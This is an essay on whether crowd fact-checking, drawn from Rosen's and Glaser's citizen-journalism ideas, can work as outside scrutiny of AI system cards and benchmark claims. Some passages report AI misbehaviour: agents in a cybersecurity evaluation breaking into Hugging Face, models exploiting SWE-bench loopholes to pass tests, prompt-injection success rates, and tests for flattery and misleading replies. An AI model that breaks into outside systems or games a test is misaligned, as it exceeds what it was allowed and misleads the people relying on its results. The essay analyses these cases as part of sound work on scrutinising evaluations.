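# Open publishing and crowd fact-checking as a model for outside scrutiny of AI evaluations and incident reports

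## Open publishing, reader fact-checking and what AI developers publish

In crowd fact-checking, many people, mostly unpaid and unselected, check claims that someone else has published. The practice spread with the first blogs, which gave readers who knew a subject better than the reporter an easy way to point out errors in public. Readers can now check AI developers' claims in the same way. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release new models with a long document on how the model did in tests and how dangerous the company thinks it is, and outsiders often have no other account of those tests. Crowd fact-checking of such a document can fail at several points. Enough people with the right knowledge have to read it, and the error has to be visible to them. Somebody then has to sort sound complaints from mistaken ones, and the company has to correct the text and reach the people who relied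 on it.

Two writers described the newspaper version in 2006. In *Open Source Journalism*, Poynder drew on an interview with Jay Rosen, a New York University journalism professor who wrote the blog PressThink, to recount a 1990s campaign Rosen had helped lead to bring the press closer to the public. In *Your Guide to Citizen Journalism*, published on MediaShift, the site he ran, journalist Mark Glaser explained to beginners how people without journalistic training could create, add to or fact-check the news, alone or with others (Glaser, 2006).

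That definition covers several activities, which differ in who writes the text and who is accountable for its mistakes. These differences matter when the text is a company's report on its own product.

### Open publishing

Open publishing lets anyone post without an editor selecting material first. The usual example is Indymedia, a network of activist news sites that began in Seattle in November 1999, around the protests against the World Trade Organization. The group Community Activist Technology supplied the software. According to *Reclaim the Streets, Reclaim the Code*, people could upload text, sound, photographs or video and see them on the front page within minutes, and more than 40 Indymedia sites eventually ran the same system.

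Matthew Arnison, one of the group's founders, gave the practice its name and theory. In *Crazy Ideas for Webcasting* (2000), he wrote that older media split people into storytellers, who have a transmitter or a printing press, and an audience, who don't, and that people then excused the split by assuming that most of the audience had nothing creative to offer. In March 2001 he compared open publishing with free software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, copy and change. As Surf Wiki's *Open publishing* summarises the comparison, readers can watch other people make editorial decisions and can join in, and if they think the software should shape those decisions differently, they can copy it and build their own version. The media scholar Axel Bruns, in *Stuff That Matters*, quotes a list of principles that open news sites adopted from programmers, including peer review and authority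 based on reputation rather than the power to punish.

The comparison between open publishing and software holds for the process but is weaker for the product. A programmer who suspects a bug can run the program to check. A reader who suspects that a report of a street protest is false can only post a different account next to the first, because the protest can't be repeated. Open publishing lets readers contradict reports freely, but it makes nobody responsible for correcting them.

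### Pro-am journalism

Rosen uses the term "pro-am journalism" for reporting that professional editors and volunteers do together. In *Designs for a Networked Beat* (PressThink, 2013), he describes a similar approach, "networked reporting", in which many people contribute and a few complete the work. OhmyNews, a South Korean site that started in 2000, is an early example of professionals and amateurs sharing a publication. Glaser describes it as a mix of professional and citizen reporting, with small payments to citizens for their more popular stories.

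Rosen kept the professionals because, he told Poynder, political and social institutions are too dense and complicated for ordinary citizens to penetrate unaided. That leaves an editor who can reject a bad contribution and whose job includes answering for the result. Some sites fall between Rosen's model and Indymedia. Bruns, in *Gatewatching Introduction*, uses the phrase "open submission, but closed editing" for sites where anybody may send in a story but staff decide what runs, and contrasts them with sites whose users also do the editing.

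### Checking a text that somebody else wrote

Crowd fact-checkers point out what is wrong in an existing text, for which its publisher takes responsibility, and explain why; they don't produce news themselves. In an early example from 1999, staff at Jane's, a defence and security publisher, doubted that a draft article on cyber-terrorism was good enough, so they asked the readers of Slashdot about it. Slashdot is a technology news site with many expert users. Its readers improved the article, and Rosen, writing on PressThink, dates his interest in the subject to that episode.

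A developer that asks outsiders to review its safety report is in the position of Jane's. The crowd doesn't write the report, as it would at Indymedia, and volunteers don't help run the tests, as they would in pro-am journalism. Some lessons from both still apply. Indymedia showed that critics don't need permission to publish, so anyone who finds a mistake in a developer's report can post it on a blog the same day. Pro-am projects show that somebody has to sort the contributions.

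The editor's role transfers badly to AI developers, though. An editor weighing a volunteer's tip about the city council is judging a claim about someone else, whereas a developer told by an outsider that its safety test is flawed has to judge a claim about itself while it has a product on sale. Evidence is also harder for outsiders to get. A blogger who doubts a newspaper story can often telephone the same witness or pull the same public record, but most of the evidence behind an AI company's report is on that company's own computers.

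### What AI developers publish

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, together with the test's tasks, scoring rule and results. Anthropic (2026) describes a simple election evaluation in the model report on its Transparency Hub. The company gives a model 300 requests it should refuse, such as a request to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate questions it should answer. Each of the 600 is a benchmark item, meaning one question or task with its reference answer.

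The developer calculates a benchmark score from the test items and may then combine scores from many tests into an index. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. Figures like these are the furthest removed from the underlying tests and include the least information about how they were calculated.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safety findings. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. Its contents list starts with a dated changelog of the company's changes after publication, then covers training data, biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests, and safeguards. The card includes OpenAI's conclusions as well as scores. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI concludes that both GPT-6.2 models meet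 its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the larger one, Astra, is the first model it has released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Such conclusions take more work to check than scores, because an outsider can accept every number and still disagree with the conclusion.

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk, that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in one sentence that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. An outsider who disputed the change would have to argue about how much a few incidents should shift an estimate, and there is no established correct answer to check against.

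An incident report is an account of a harmful or unintended event involving an AI system, its causes and the response. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Before launching its next model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, based on tests it ran after the incident. Because this claim is about something that did not happen, outsiders need the tests to check it.

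### One system card up close

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, in October 2026 and published a summary of its system card on the Transparency Hub. The summary gives detailed results. In one test, Anthropic used 61 hacking requests that break its rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as probing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6% and helped with 88.7%.

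Another test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The chance that an attacker got through within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for the older model to 7.1% for the newer one. Anthropic also reports the newer model's rates by type of task, which were 0.2% in coding, 4.0% when the model used software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. A chart compares the results with those of other developers' models. According to a note, three of these, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, did not take the screen-based tasks, so readers who miss the note will compare scores from different tests.

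Developers usually leave out the test items, the transcripts (the full record of what a model received and produced during a test) and the scoring code, which determines what counts as a refusal. The hacking test shows why an outsider would want them. It ran 61 requests ten times each, so a refusal rate of 84.3% means that Haiku 5.5 failed to refuse in about 96 of 610 attempts. The model might carry out about ten of the requests every time and refuse all the others, in which case an attacker has to find the right request. Or it might refuse nearly every attempt but occasionally fail on most of the requests, in which case an attacker only has to keep asking. Both patterns produce the same percentage, but a table of results for each item would distinguish them.

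A reader can sometimes spot a possible error in published results with arithmetic alone. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of 112 harmful tasks on a computer. No whole number of refusals out of 112 gives that figure, since 92 comes to 82.1% and 93 to 83.0%. The scores of the four other Claude models on the same test all match a whole number of refusals. A reader who wrote to the company about this would be making an objection, an outsider's specific claim that something published is wrong or unsupported. It would probably be a false alarm, an objection that turns out to be mistaken. If each task ran twice, 185 refusals in 224 attempts would explain the 82.6%. The number of runs would settle the question, but Anthropic's summary gives it for the hacking requests and not for the computer tasks.

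Some tests are far more open than others. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scores 97.9% for political even-handedness when developers access the model directly, without added instructions. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. Because the evaluation is open source, outsiders can run the same pairs, read the answers and dispute the grades. To assess the same model's honesty, Anthropic had an AI reviewer rate about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a given reply was flattery or ordinary politeness, but they would need to see the reply to judge it.

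Developers can have good reasons for withholding test items. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Publishing the results would spoil the test, since a later model could learn the answers. Readers can still object that 21 is a small number, but they can't examine whether any of the experiments was a fair question.

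People outside the companies already read these documents closely. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that visitors can compare what each developer discloses and find the gaps. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards as they appear, posted a section-by-section commentary on the GPT-6.2 card four days after its release. OpenAI had reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In one objection, Mowshowitz accepts these scores but takes them as a sign of lost ground, because Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading, and alignment to become harder, as models improve.

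### Open invitations and chosen reviewers

An open invitation is a request for checks that anyone may answer. Jane's made one to Slashdot readers. Glaser made a modest one at the end of his guide, where he asked for additions. The 34 responses included a complaint that nearly all his examples came from the United States and a long set of tips on protecting a home computer. A developer that only publishes a system card has not issued an open invitation, because although anyone may criticise the card, the company has not asked for checks or committed to reply.

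A chosen reviewer is an outside person or organization that the developer selects and gives access to unpublished material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. According to the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November 2026 card also includes a report by METR, an independent evaluator, on what the model can do. Because these results appear in the cards, the reviewers must have worked with the models before the developers published the cards.

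A reviewer chosen by the developer can see material that the public can't. For example, readers of Haiku 5.5's results have to guess the number of runs, while a reviewer with the logs can count them. But the developer decides who gets access, what they may see and often whether they can review the next model, so a reviewer who hopes to return has a reason to soften criticism. Members of the public who respond to an open invitation don't have that reason, but they can work only from what the developer publishes.

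## What Rosen and Glaser said about correcting errors

An open invitation is worth issuing only if readers can catch mistakes the publisher missed. In autumn 2006, Glaser and Rosen both wrote that readers could. Glaser was writing for beginners and mostly described what readers had already done. Rosen was planning a site that would depend on volunteers, and he had to explain how the checking would work because sceptics were asking how he would keep false reports off it.

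### Glaser's snowball

Glaser argued that a reporter's audience collectively knows more about a subject than the reporter does alone. He didn't discuss who would read a blogger's correction of a newspaper article, how anyone would decide which was right, or whether the newspaper would change its text.

He came closest to describing a mechanism when he explained how a story grows. A blogger notices something newsworthy, other people add facts, and the story can "snowball without a guiding editor" until the mainstream media cover it. He gave four examples. Bloggers kept up pressure over a racist remark by Trent Lott until Lott resigned as US Senate majority leader in 2002. Internet users worked out that the star of the Lonelygirl15 videos was an actress from New Zealand. A former Lockheed Martin engineer used YouTube to publicise security flaws in Coast Guard ships after the media had ignored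 him, and the Washington Post later took up the story. Bloggers also helped discredit documents that CBS had used in a 2004 report on President Bush's National Guard service. Only this last example is about readers finding an error in published news.

All four are successes, so they don't show how often readers miss an error or complain about something that was right. A snowball is also a poor way to sort true claims from false ones, because it grows as more people repeat a story, and people repeat false stories too.

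### Rosen's six safeguards

In July 2006, Rosen proposed NewAssignment.Net, a non-profit site where professionals and amateurs would produce journalism together. In the plan Poynter (2006) outlined, story ideas would pass through a filter, and volunteers would then do the first round of fieldwork. Professional journalists would finish the job "so the work holds up", Rosen wrote in the launch text, which appears in Truthdig's *NYU Prof Launches Experiment in ‘Open-Source’ Journalism*.

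A Slashdot reader asked what would stop "mob-rule" reports from spreading as fact. In Slashdot's *Citizen Journalism Expert Jay Rosen Answers Your Questions*, Rosen admitted that he couldn't yet say how he would build a checking system, but said the site would fail without one. He expected some volunteers to slant their reports without realising it and some paid operatives to pose as ordinary citizens. He also thought people would try harder to game the site as it became more successful. He then offered six partial answers, which he hoped would work in combination.

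Rosen began with full-time editors, who would handle every assignment several times before publication. Everything the site published would carry an editor's name. He called this system simple and proven, but not complete. It also cost money, and he had accepted $100,000 from the news agency Reuters to pay for an editor. The journalist Scott Rosenberg (2006), in *Rosen on NewAssignment.net*, agreed that good editors were central, but thought they would also need political skill to hold together contributors who disagreed with one another. Rosenberg quoted a suggestion from one of Rosen's correspondents that an editor under pressure from a wealthy donor could tell the contributors and draw on their support.

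Rosen also hoped for a culture in which loyal users watched the site for mistakes, fraud and manipulation. He added that it would be foolish to expect such a culture just because the site depended on it.

Rosen's next answer was that "Given enough eyeballs, all facts can be checked." This adapts a saying among open-source programmers that enough eyeballs make every bug shallow, which researchers have since tested on real software. Rosen, however, proposed a small team to check what the larger group sent in. He wanted to recruit retired journalists and other "natural born sticklers", and he hoped their work would eventually be better than the industry standard. A professional fact-checker had already emailed to offer help.

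The site had to make verification easy. Editors needed to be able to tell apart raw material, material checked once, and material checked twice. Rosen's developers planned to build this with open-source tools and to publish tutorials and write-ups as they went, because he thought fact-checking had to become an open practice too.

Rosen also expected reputations to help. He cited a rule of thumb that out of 100 people online, one will create something, ten will comment on it or improve it, and 89 will only look. On a site with 10,000 users, that would mean about 100 regular contributors, few enough for editors to learn who was reliable. The drawback is that a specialist who corrects a single article about her own field has no track record, and Glaser's argument about the audience's knowledge depends on people like her.

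Finally, Rosen asked the Slashdot readers whether anyone on the web had already faced the problem of making volunteer contributors reliable, and whether it had proved unsolvable. He wanted to learn from earlier projects but offered no findings about them.

All six answers are about material that volunteers send to Rosen's own site, mostly before it appears. Correcting a text that another organization has already published is different, because the people who find the error can't change it. But volunteers send in objections too, so a publisher could sort them with the same editors, labels and reputation records.

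Rosen was cautious about how far any of this would work. When another reader asked whether citizen journalism would correct itself as it grew, he replied that this was "not likely to happen on its own". Discussing Bluffton Today, a South Carolina newspaper that gave everyone in its community a blog, he warned that more writers might require more editors, and that the site would have almost no value unedited. Kennedy (2006), in *Jay Rosen on NewAssignment.Net*, reported that Rosen told a Harvard audience that November that NewAssignment.Net would most likely fizzle out within two or three years, and that he had designed it for others to imitate. CJR's *Jay Rosen on the Digital Revolution That Wasn’t* (2025) discusses where the whole movement went wrong. Rosen's 2006 answers set out a design for a system he had not yet built, so they are not evidence that it would work.

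### Waiting to see whether a story holds up

A few months before he answered the Slashdot readers, Rosen described a much looser practice to the Wall Street Journal. He said the system for keeping unverifiable reports out of the news had "totally broken down" online, and people had replaced it with a "let's see if this holds up" philosophy. According to MPR News' *WSJ discovers blogs changing politics*, he thought the new approach had merit but admitted that major news organizations couldn't or shouldn't adopt it.

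The Journal was writing about a May 2006 report on the news site Truthout that Karl Rove, an adviser to President Bush, had been indicted in the investigation into who leaked CIA officer Valerie Plame's identity. Salon's *Karl Rove, Jason Leopold and the hunt for the truth* (2006) disputed Rosen's description of how bloggers had reacted. Some had accepted the story at once, but many had started checking it. The blog TalkLeft interviewed Rove's lawyer, Rove's spokesman and the Truthout reporter. John Aravosis of Americablog reasoned that everyone would have heard about an indictment that was already 36 hours old. Salon sent the reporter three specific questions and got a reply that answered none of them.

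The doubters had taken about three days to reach their view, and they were right. Prosecutors never charged Rove. But the bloggers couldn't settle the matter at the time because they couldn't see what the grand jury had done. They could only weigh the reporter's record, the denials and the plausibility of the story. Marc Ash of Truthout told Salon that the site was correct and that paperwork would eventually prove it. In June the New York Times reported that "the liberal blogosphere" had wrongly predicted an indictment, and Salon called that report unfair. Anyone who read only the Times would not have learned that bloggers had been among the first to question the story.

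Waiting to see whether a story is accurate works best when a later event will settle the question, as the end of the investigation did here. Many claims are never tested this way. For example, no later event will show whether OpenAI's public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

### Rosen's definition and his point about filters

In 2008 Rosen defined citizen journalism as what happens when "the people formerly known as the audience" use the press tools they now own "to inform one another". Rising Voices quotes him describing these people as having once been on the receiving end of a one-way media system, in which a few firms spoke loudly and everyone else listened in isolation. The definition covers who publishes and for whom, but it does not require anyone to check anything. A false rumour that one neighbour posts and another reads would meet it.

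Rosen discussed quality separately in *If Bloggers Had No Ethics Blogging Would Have Failed, But it Didn't* (2008), his notes for a conference talk, published on PressThink. He argued that when publishing was expensive, the press needed gatekeepers to decide what got in. Once publishing is cheap and there is too much to read, people need filters to find what is worth their time. The hard part for a writer is then getting picked up, since a post that nobody links to or discusses won't "stick". Even a sound objection posted on a blog has to get picked up in the same way.

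Rosen also warned that although anyone can take part, not everyone will, because people need time and a reason. He listed the habits that had earned good bloggers their readers' trust, the first being that they correct themselves "early, easily and often".

### The argument in five steps

The argument has five steps, and a published error can survive if any one of them fails. Neither Rosen nor Glaser set out the whole argument in order, so this report pieces it together from what they wrote and fills in some gaps.

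1. Someone outside the publisher knows enough to spot the error. Both men argued for this, and it is the only step that Glaser defended. Rosen returned to it in PressThink's *Look you're right okay but you're also wrong* (2013), where he told journalists that their users, in the aggregate, know more than they do about most things and are in many more places. He had also appealed to a common experience in his Slashdot answers: people who have really mastered a subject find basic mistakes in news stories about it. The difficulty is in the words "in the aggregate". An audience's combined knowledge is no use unless the person who knows about a claim happens to read it. Minnesota Public Radio tried to get around this by building a database of listeners who were willing to share what they knew. Bill Buzenberg, who described the project at a Harvard conference covered by MacKinnon (2005), in *Blogging,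 Journalism & Credibility*, said it was meant to reach knowledgeable people who didn't write online.

2. The published material lets that person see the error. Rosen argued for this and Glaser didn't discuss it. In January 2005 Rosen urged the CBS programme 60 Minutes to put online the full transcript and video of every interview it conducted for a segment. Around the time of the Harvard conference that month, David Berlind of the technology site ZDNet tried something similar, releasing the audio of an interview so that listeners could compare it with his column. Poynder made the point with a software analogy, writing that bloggers had become good at finding errors as the "code" of news reporting became more open. There was an objection, though. John Bonné of MSNBC asked the conference whether too much transparency would help people tear up stories that showed them in a bad light.

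3. Enough people look. Rosen argued for this with conditions, while Glaser took it for granted, since his snowball begins rolling only once people have joined in. The eyeballs slogan makes it sound easy, but Rosen planned to recruit his checkers and thought hard about why anyone would volunteer. Everyone he had consulted about open-source projects had told him that he had to understand what would motivate contributors.

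4. Someone tells valid objections from false alarms. Most of Rosen's safeguards bear on this step, and Glaser left it out. At the Harvard conference Judith Donath, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, explained why it is difficult. When people attack you online, she said, "it is hard to know when that attack is noise", and judging other people's honesty takes time that most readers don't have, so a few people have to do it for everyone else. The conference organizers had just had a taste of this. Their list of participants drew 78 comments in less than five days, nearly all of them highly critical. MacKinnon, who compiled the conference report, wrote that a large number of the comments on the conference blog were nothing but personal attacks, while many others made important points about blogging and journalism.

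5. The publisher corrects the error, and the correction reaches the people who relied on it. Rosen argued for the first half. He told bloggers to correct themselves "early and often", and to do the same for the major media, after checking their own facts first. He didn't explain how to make a newspaper accept a correction from a blogger. Neither he nor Glaser discussed how to reach people who had read the original and moved on, although Rosen's remarks about getting picked up suggest why that would be hard.

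### The short version

Before Rosen answered the Slashdot readers, many people already held a much simpler view, that errors will get fixed if people are allowed to publish. Its best-known advocate was Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, who made the argument in "Bad News", an essay in the New York Times Book Review of 31 July 2005. PJ Media's *Posner On The Blogosphere And Big Media* (2005) quotes a passage in which he conceded that no individual blog is guaranteed to be accurate, but thought the blogosphere as a whole had "a better error-correction machinery" than conventional media because it quickly pools and sifts huge amounts of information. In Posner's account, the crowd does this sifting without the full-time editors and team of experienced checkers that Rosen wanted for the job.

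Technology Liberation Front (2007), a technology policy blog, gave a more careful version. It argued that if a blogger is careless with the facts, another blogger probably has the knowledge and the audience to expose the mistake. A newspaper's correction appears only if the newspaper chooses to print it, and is unlikely to reach many of the original's readers. This is a good criticism of newspapers, and it fills a gap that Rosen and Glaser had left, but it applies to blogs as well. The second blogger's audience may not overlap much with the first's, so the people who believed the mistake may not hear about it. The second blogger may also be the one who is wrong.

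By 2008 some news sites had turned the idea into a policy. In *Editors*, the journalist Tom Stites (2008) described sites that bragged about their "publish first, edit later" approach and counted on readers to flag errors for free. Stites thought bloggers might manage without editors but news organizations could not, because complicated reporting needs coordination, continuity and skill. He thought the web helped editors most by finally letting them hear from large numbers of readers. Like Rosen, he wanted readers' knowledge to go to an editor who could act on it.

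The short version keeps the claim that readers know things and assumes that enough of them will look. It leaves out the editors, the recruited checkers, the record of who had been reliable, and the access to raw material that Rosen had wanted from 60 Minutes. It also implies that a report that has drawn no corrections is probably accurate, since readers fix errors automatically. On Rosen's account, it might just as easily be that nobody qualified has read the report, or that nobody outside could see its errors. An AI developer that publishes a system card and hears no complaints can't tell which of these has happened unless it knows who read the card and what they were able to check.

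## Can outsiders see the error?

Glaser's best example of readers correcting the news was the CBS story about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard, which 60 Minutes II ran on 8 September 2004. The story relied on four memos from the early 1970s that carried the name of Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had supervised Bush and since died. CBS put copies of the memos on its website, so people who doubted the story could study them.

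### What bloggers could tell from the CBS memos

The first objection appeared 19 minutes into the programme. *Blog-Gate* (Pein, 2005) traced it to an Air Force officer posting on a conservative website. Nearly four hours later a lawyer in Atlanta joined in, and other blogs soon repeated the charge that someone had forged the memos on a computer.

A copy of a memo shows its typeface, spacing, layout and wording, but not its paper, its ink or where it had been for thirty years. Bill Burkett, the former Guardsman who gave the memos to CBS, claimed to have burned the originals after faxing copies. Pein wrote that credible document examiners conceded that nobody can authenticate a copy with absolute certainty.

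Bloggers treated the typeface as important evidence, but much of what they said about it was wrong. A popular argument was that no typewriter of the period could print a small raised "th" after a number, but some could. Joseph Newcomer, a computer scientist, retyped a memo in Microsoft Word in under five minutes, got a nearly perfect match, and declared the memo a modern forgery "without any doubt". Pein objected that people can reproduce almost any document in Word. This understates the strength of the evidence a little, since most typewritten pages wouldn't match Word so closely after five minutes' work. But the match proves forgery only if no typewriter of the time could have produced the same page, and Newcomer couldn't learn that from Word.

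Peter Tytell, a document examiner from a family of typewriter experts, gave his findings to the panel that CBS appointed two weeks after the broadcast. The panel's summary, *Peter Tytell's Analysis of Typestyle Issues*, shows how much specialist knowledge it took to identify the memos' typeface. An Olympia manual typewriter of the period had a "th" key, but it printed the letters underlined and level with the number, while the memo's "th" was raised and had no line. The Olympia also gave every letter the same width, while the memos' letters varied in width. Tytell found no match in a reference book of typewriter faces or among IBM's 18 proportionally spaced styles. The closest candidate was the IBM Selectric Composer, an expensive machine used mostly by printers, but the opening of its G and the width of its M and W differed from the memos'. He concluded that the typeface was Times New Roman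 and that the memos came from a computer.

Even Tytell admitted that repeated copying had made the comparison "to some extent a subjective call". The panel found his reasoning persuasive but wouldn't say for certain that he had ruled out every typewriter. It did establish that CBS had failed to authenticate the memos before using them. CBS then removed four executives, as PBS's *CBS News Executives Ousted Over National Guard Scandal* reported. Part of the evidence for the panel's finding was inside CBS, where bloggers couldn't see it. That evidence included what the network's experts had told CBS, and the lawyer James Goodale disputed the panel's treatment of those experts in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the best qualified of them had told CBS there was no reason to think the memos inauthentic, and that the other three had given opinions only on the signatures.

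The bloggers were probably right about the memos, though often for bad reasons. A critic in the Washington Examiner fairly objected that Pein's case against them rested largely on treating the forgery as unproven. It's less clear how much the bloggers contributed to CBS's retraction. A 2005 Pew study credited a combination of factors, only some of them related to blogs. Reason's *Agenda Bender*, written during the dispute, guessed that the forgery would have come out anyway, but later.

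The case supports the first step of the argument, since people outside CBS knew enough to find the error, although their knowledge was scattered. Tytell knew typewriters, while Bobby Hodges, Killian's former superior, thought the typing looked fine but rejected the memos because of 21 mistakes in their military language. Most of the bloggers had neither kind of expertise. The second step held only because CBS had posted the documents. The images could reveal a fault in the evidence but not settle whether the story was true, since Killian's secretary told CBS that the memos might be fake and still accurate about Bush.

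### Four levels of access

Readers of a system card can rarely examine the evidence the way CBS's viewers could. How much they can check depends on what the developer or the test's maker has released besides the report.

| What outsiders have | Errors they can find | Errors they still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Wrong labels, figures that don't add up, missing margins of error, conclusions that the results don't support | Faults in the test |
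| Test items, transcripts and scoring code | Wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions, faulty scoring, ways for a model to cheat | Scores that nobody else could reproduce |
| The model itself | Scores that change when someone repeats the test | The reason for the change |
| Internal data | Unreported runs, omitted results, training on the test items | Whatever the developer never recorded |

An outsider can have one kind of access without the one above it in the table. For example, anyone can pay to use a popular model and still not know what questions its developer asked it. The public almost never gets internal data, though developers show parts of it to chosen reviewers.

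### Errors in the report alone

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Everyone else had only the PDF, which makes the release a useful test of how much a reader can work out from a document alone.

One reader noticed a chart labeled "Dishonesty rate" on which Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80.0%. The title and surrounding text suggested that the chart showed honesty instead. A few pages later, a chart of hallucinations (information that a model makes up) seemed to have the same fault, which made Mythos Preview appear to hallucinate far more than the other models. The reader gave the file to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to look for problems in the charts, and it flagged both.

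The reader was almost certainly right about the first chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outsider's digest of the system card, gives the same 80.0% as an honesty rate on questions with a false premise. Opus 4.6 scored 76.0% on that test and the small Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7%. If those were dishonesty rates, Anthropic's newest model would be its least honest, which would conflict with the system card's description of it as the company's best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures".

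There is no evidence that Anthropic corrected either chart. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has four entries, all dated 8 April, the day after publication. None mentions these charts, but the complaint may have come later. The digest's correct reading doesn't show that Anthropic had changed the label, because its writer could have worked out the meaning from the text, as the reader did. Anthropic does list fixes this small. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it recorded that it had put the wrong model name on figures in three sections.

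The four corrections Anthropic made to the Mythos Preview card show which errors a careful reader would have missed. Anyone could have spotted the two typos in model names. A reader who knew a certain public leaderboard could have noticed that Anthropic was using the leaderboard's name for an internal version. But Anthropic also removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from Opus 4.6, and no one could have caught that error without the transcripts. The last correction brought the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, into line with the latest version of the group's report. Eleos, or anyone else with a copy of that report, could have seen the mistake.

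Outsiders can see some weaknesses in an evaluation by reading the report, without running any tests, because something is missing from it. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review in which 42 researchers examined 445 benchmarks. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether one model's lead over another is real or due to chance. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. These gaps show only that a conclusion lacks support, and it may still be true.

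### Errors in the items, transcripts and code

SWE-bench Verified tests programming by giving a model real bugs from open-source software and running automatic checks on the repaired code. Developers widely quote the results when they launch a model. In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a manager at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that the lab had found "multiple loopholes" in the test, according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn*. The test sometimes left traces of the real repair where a model could find them, so a model could pass by looking up the fix instead of working it out.

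Meta's researchers could find this because SWE-bench Verified's tasks and code were public. Nobody could have found it in a table of scores, where both kinds of pass count the same. The researchers didn't need permission from the companies whose scores were in doubt, some of which compete with Meta. Kahn posted the finding publicly, so other programmers could check it too.

A loophole does not prove that any given score is too high. Finding out how often models used it requires reading the transcript of each run, and developers often don't release those transcripts. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, gives an example of what such reading can reveal. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level mathematics problem that no model had solved before, but a preliminary analysis suggested that it had come across a 2011 paper that let it skip much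 of the work. The answer and the score were correct, but the result was weaker evidence of the model's mathematical ability than it first appeared.

### Re-running the test

An outsider with access to a model and a test can repeat the measurement. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, for models released between 2023 and 2025. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own.

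For each model, Epoch divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch's own score, which measures how far chance might have moved that score. A gap of about 1.96 standard errors or more would have counted as significant, and none came close. The table's last column gives that threshold in percentage points, calculated from Epoch's standard errors.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap | Gap needed for significance |
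|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. Its results are good evidence against large exaggeration on this test, but weaker evidence against small exaggeration, because a developer that added three points to its score would have passed in every row. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but this is only weak evidence of exaggeration, since eight coin tosses give six or more heads about one time in seven. For Mistral, which hadn't reported a score, Epoch used a third party's result that the company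 endorsed. Epoch also warned that the finding might not carry over to other benchmarks.

It didn't carry over to FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch built with OpenAI's money. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model had solved 32% of the problems, but Epoch got 11% when it re-ran the test. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's explanation that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing time, or tested it on a different set of problems. "We lack full insight into their methods," Epoch added. Only OpenAI had the records that would explain the gap.

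Test settings can affect a model's score even when nobody is hiding anything. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% in an ordinary run and 29% when Epoch let it write ten times as much while working. Epoch also reported in a footnote that a bug had made it run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high, as intended. Outsiders who repeat a test make mistakes too, so their error may be the reason their score doesn't match the developer's.

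A repeat run can also miss errors in the answer key, because it uses the same questions and the same key. If the key is wrong, the developer and the outsider will mark the same correct answers as wrong, and their scores will agree.

### FrontierMath's hidden errors

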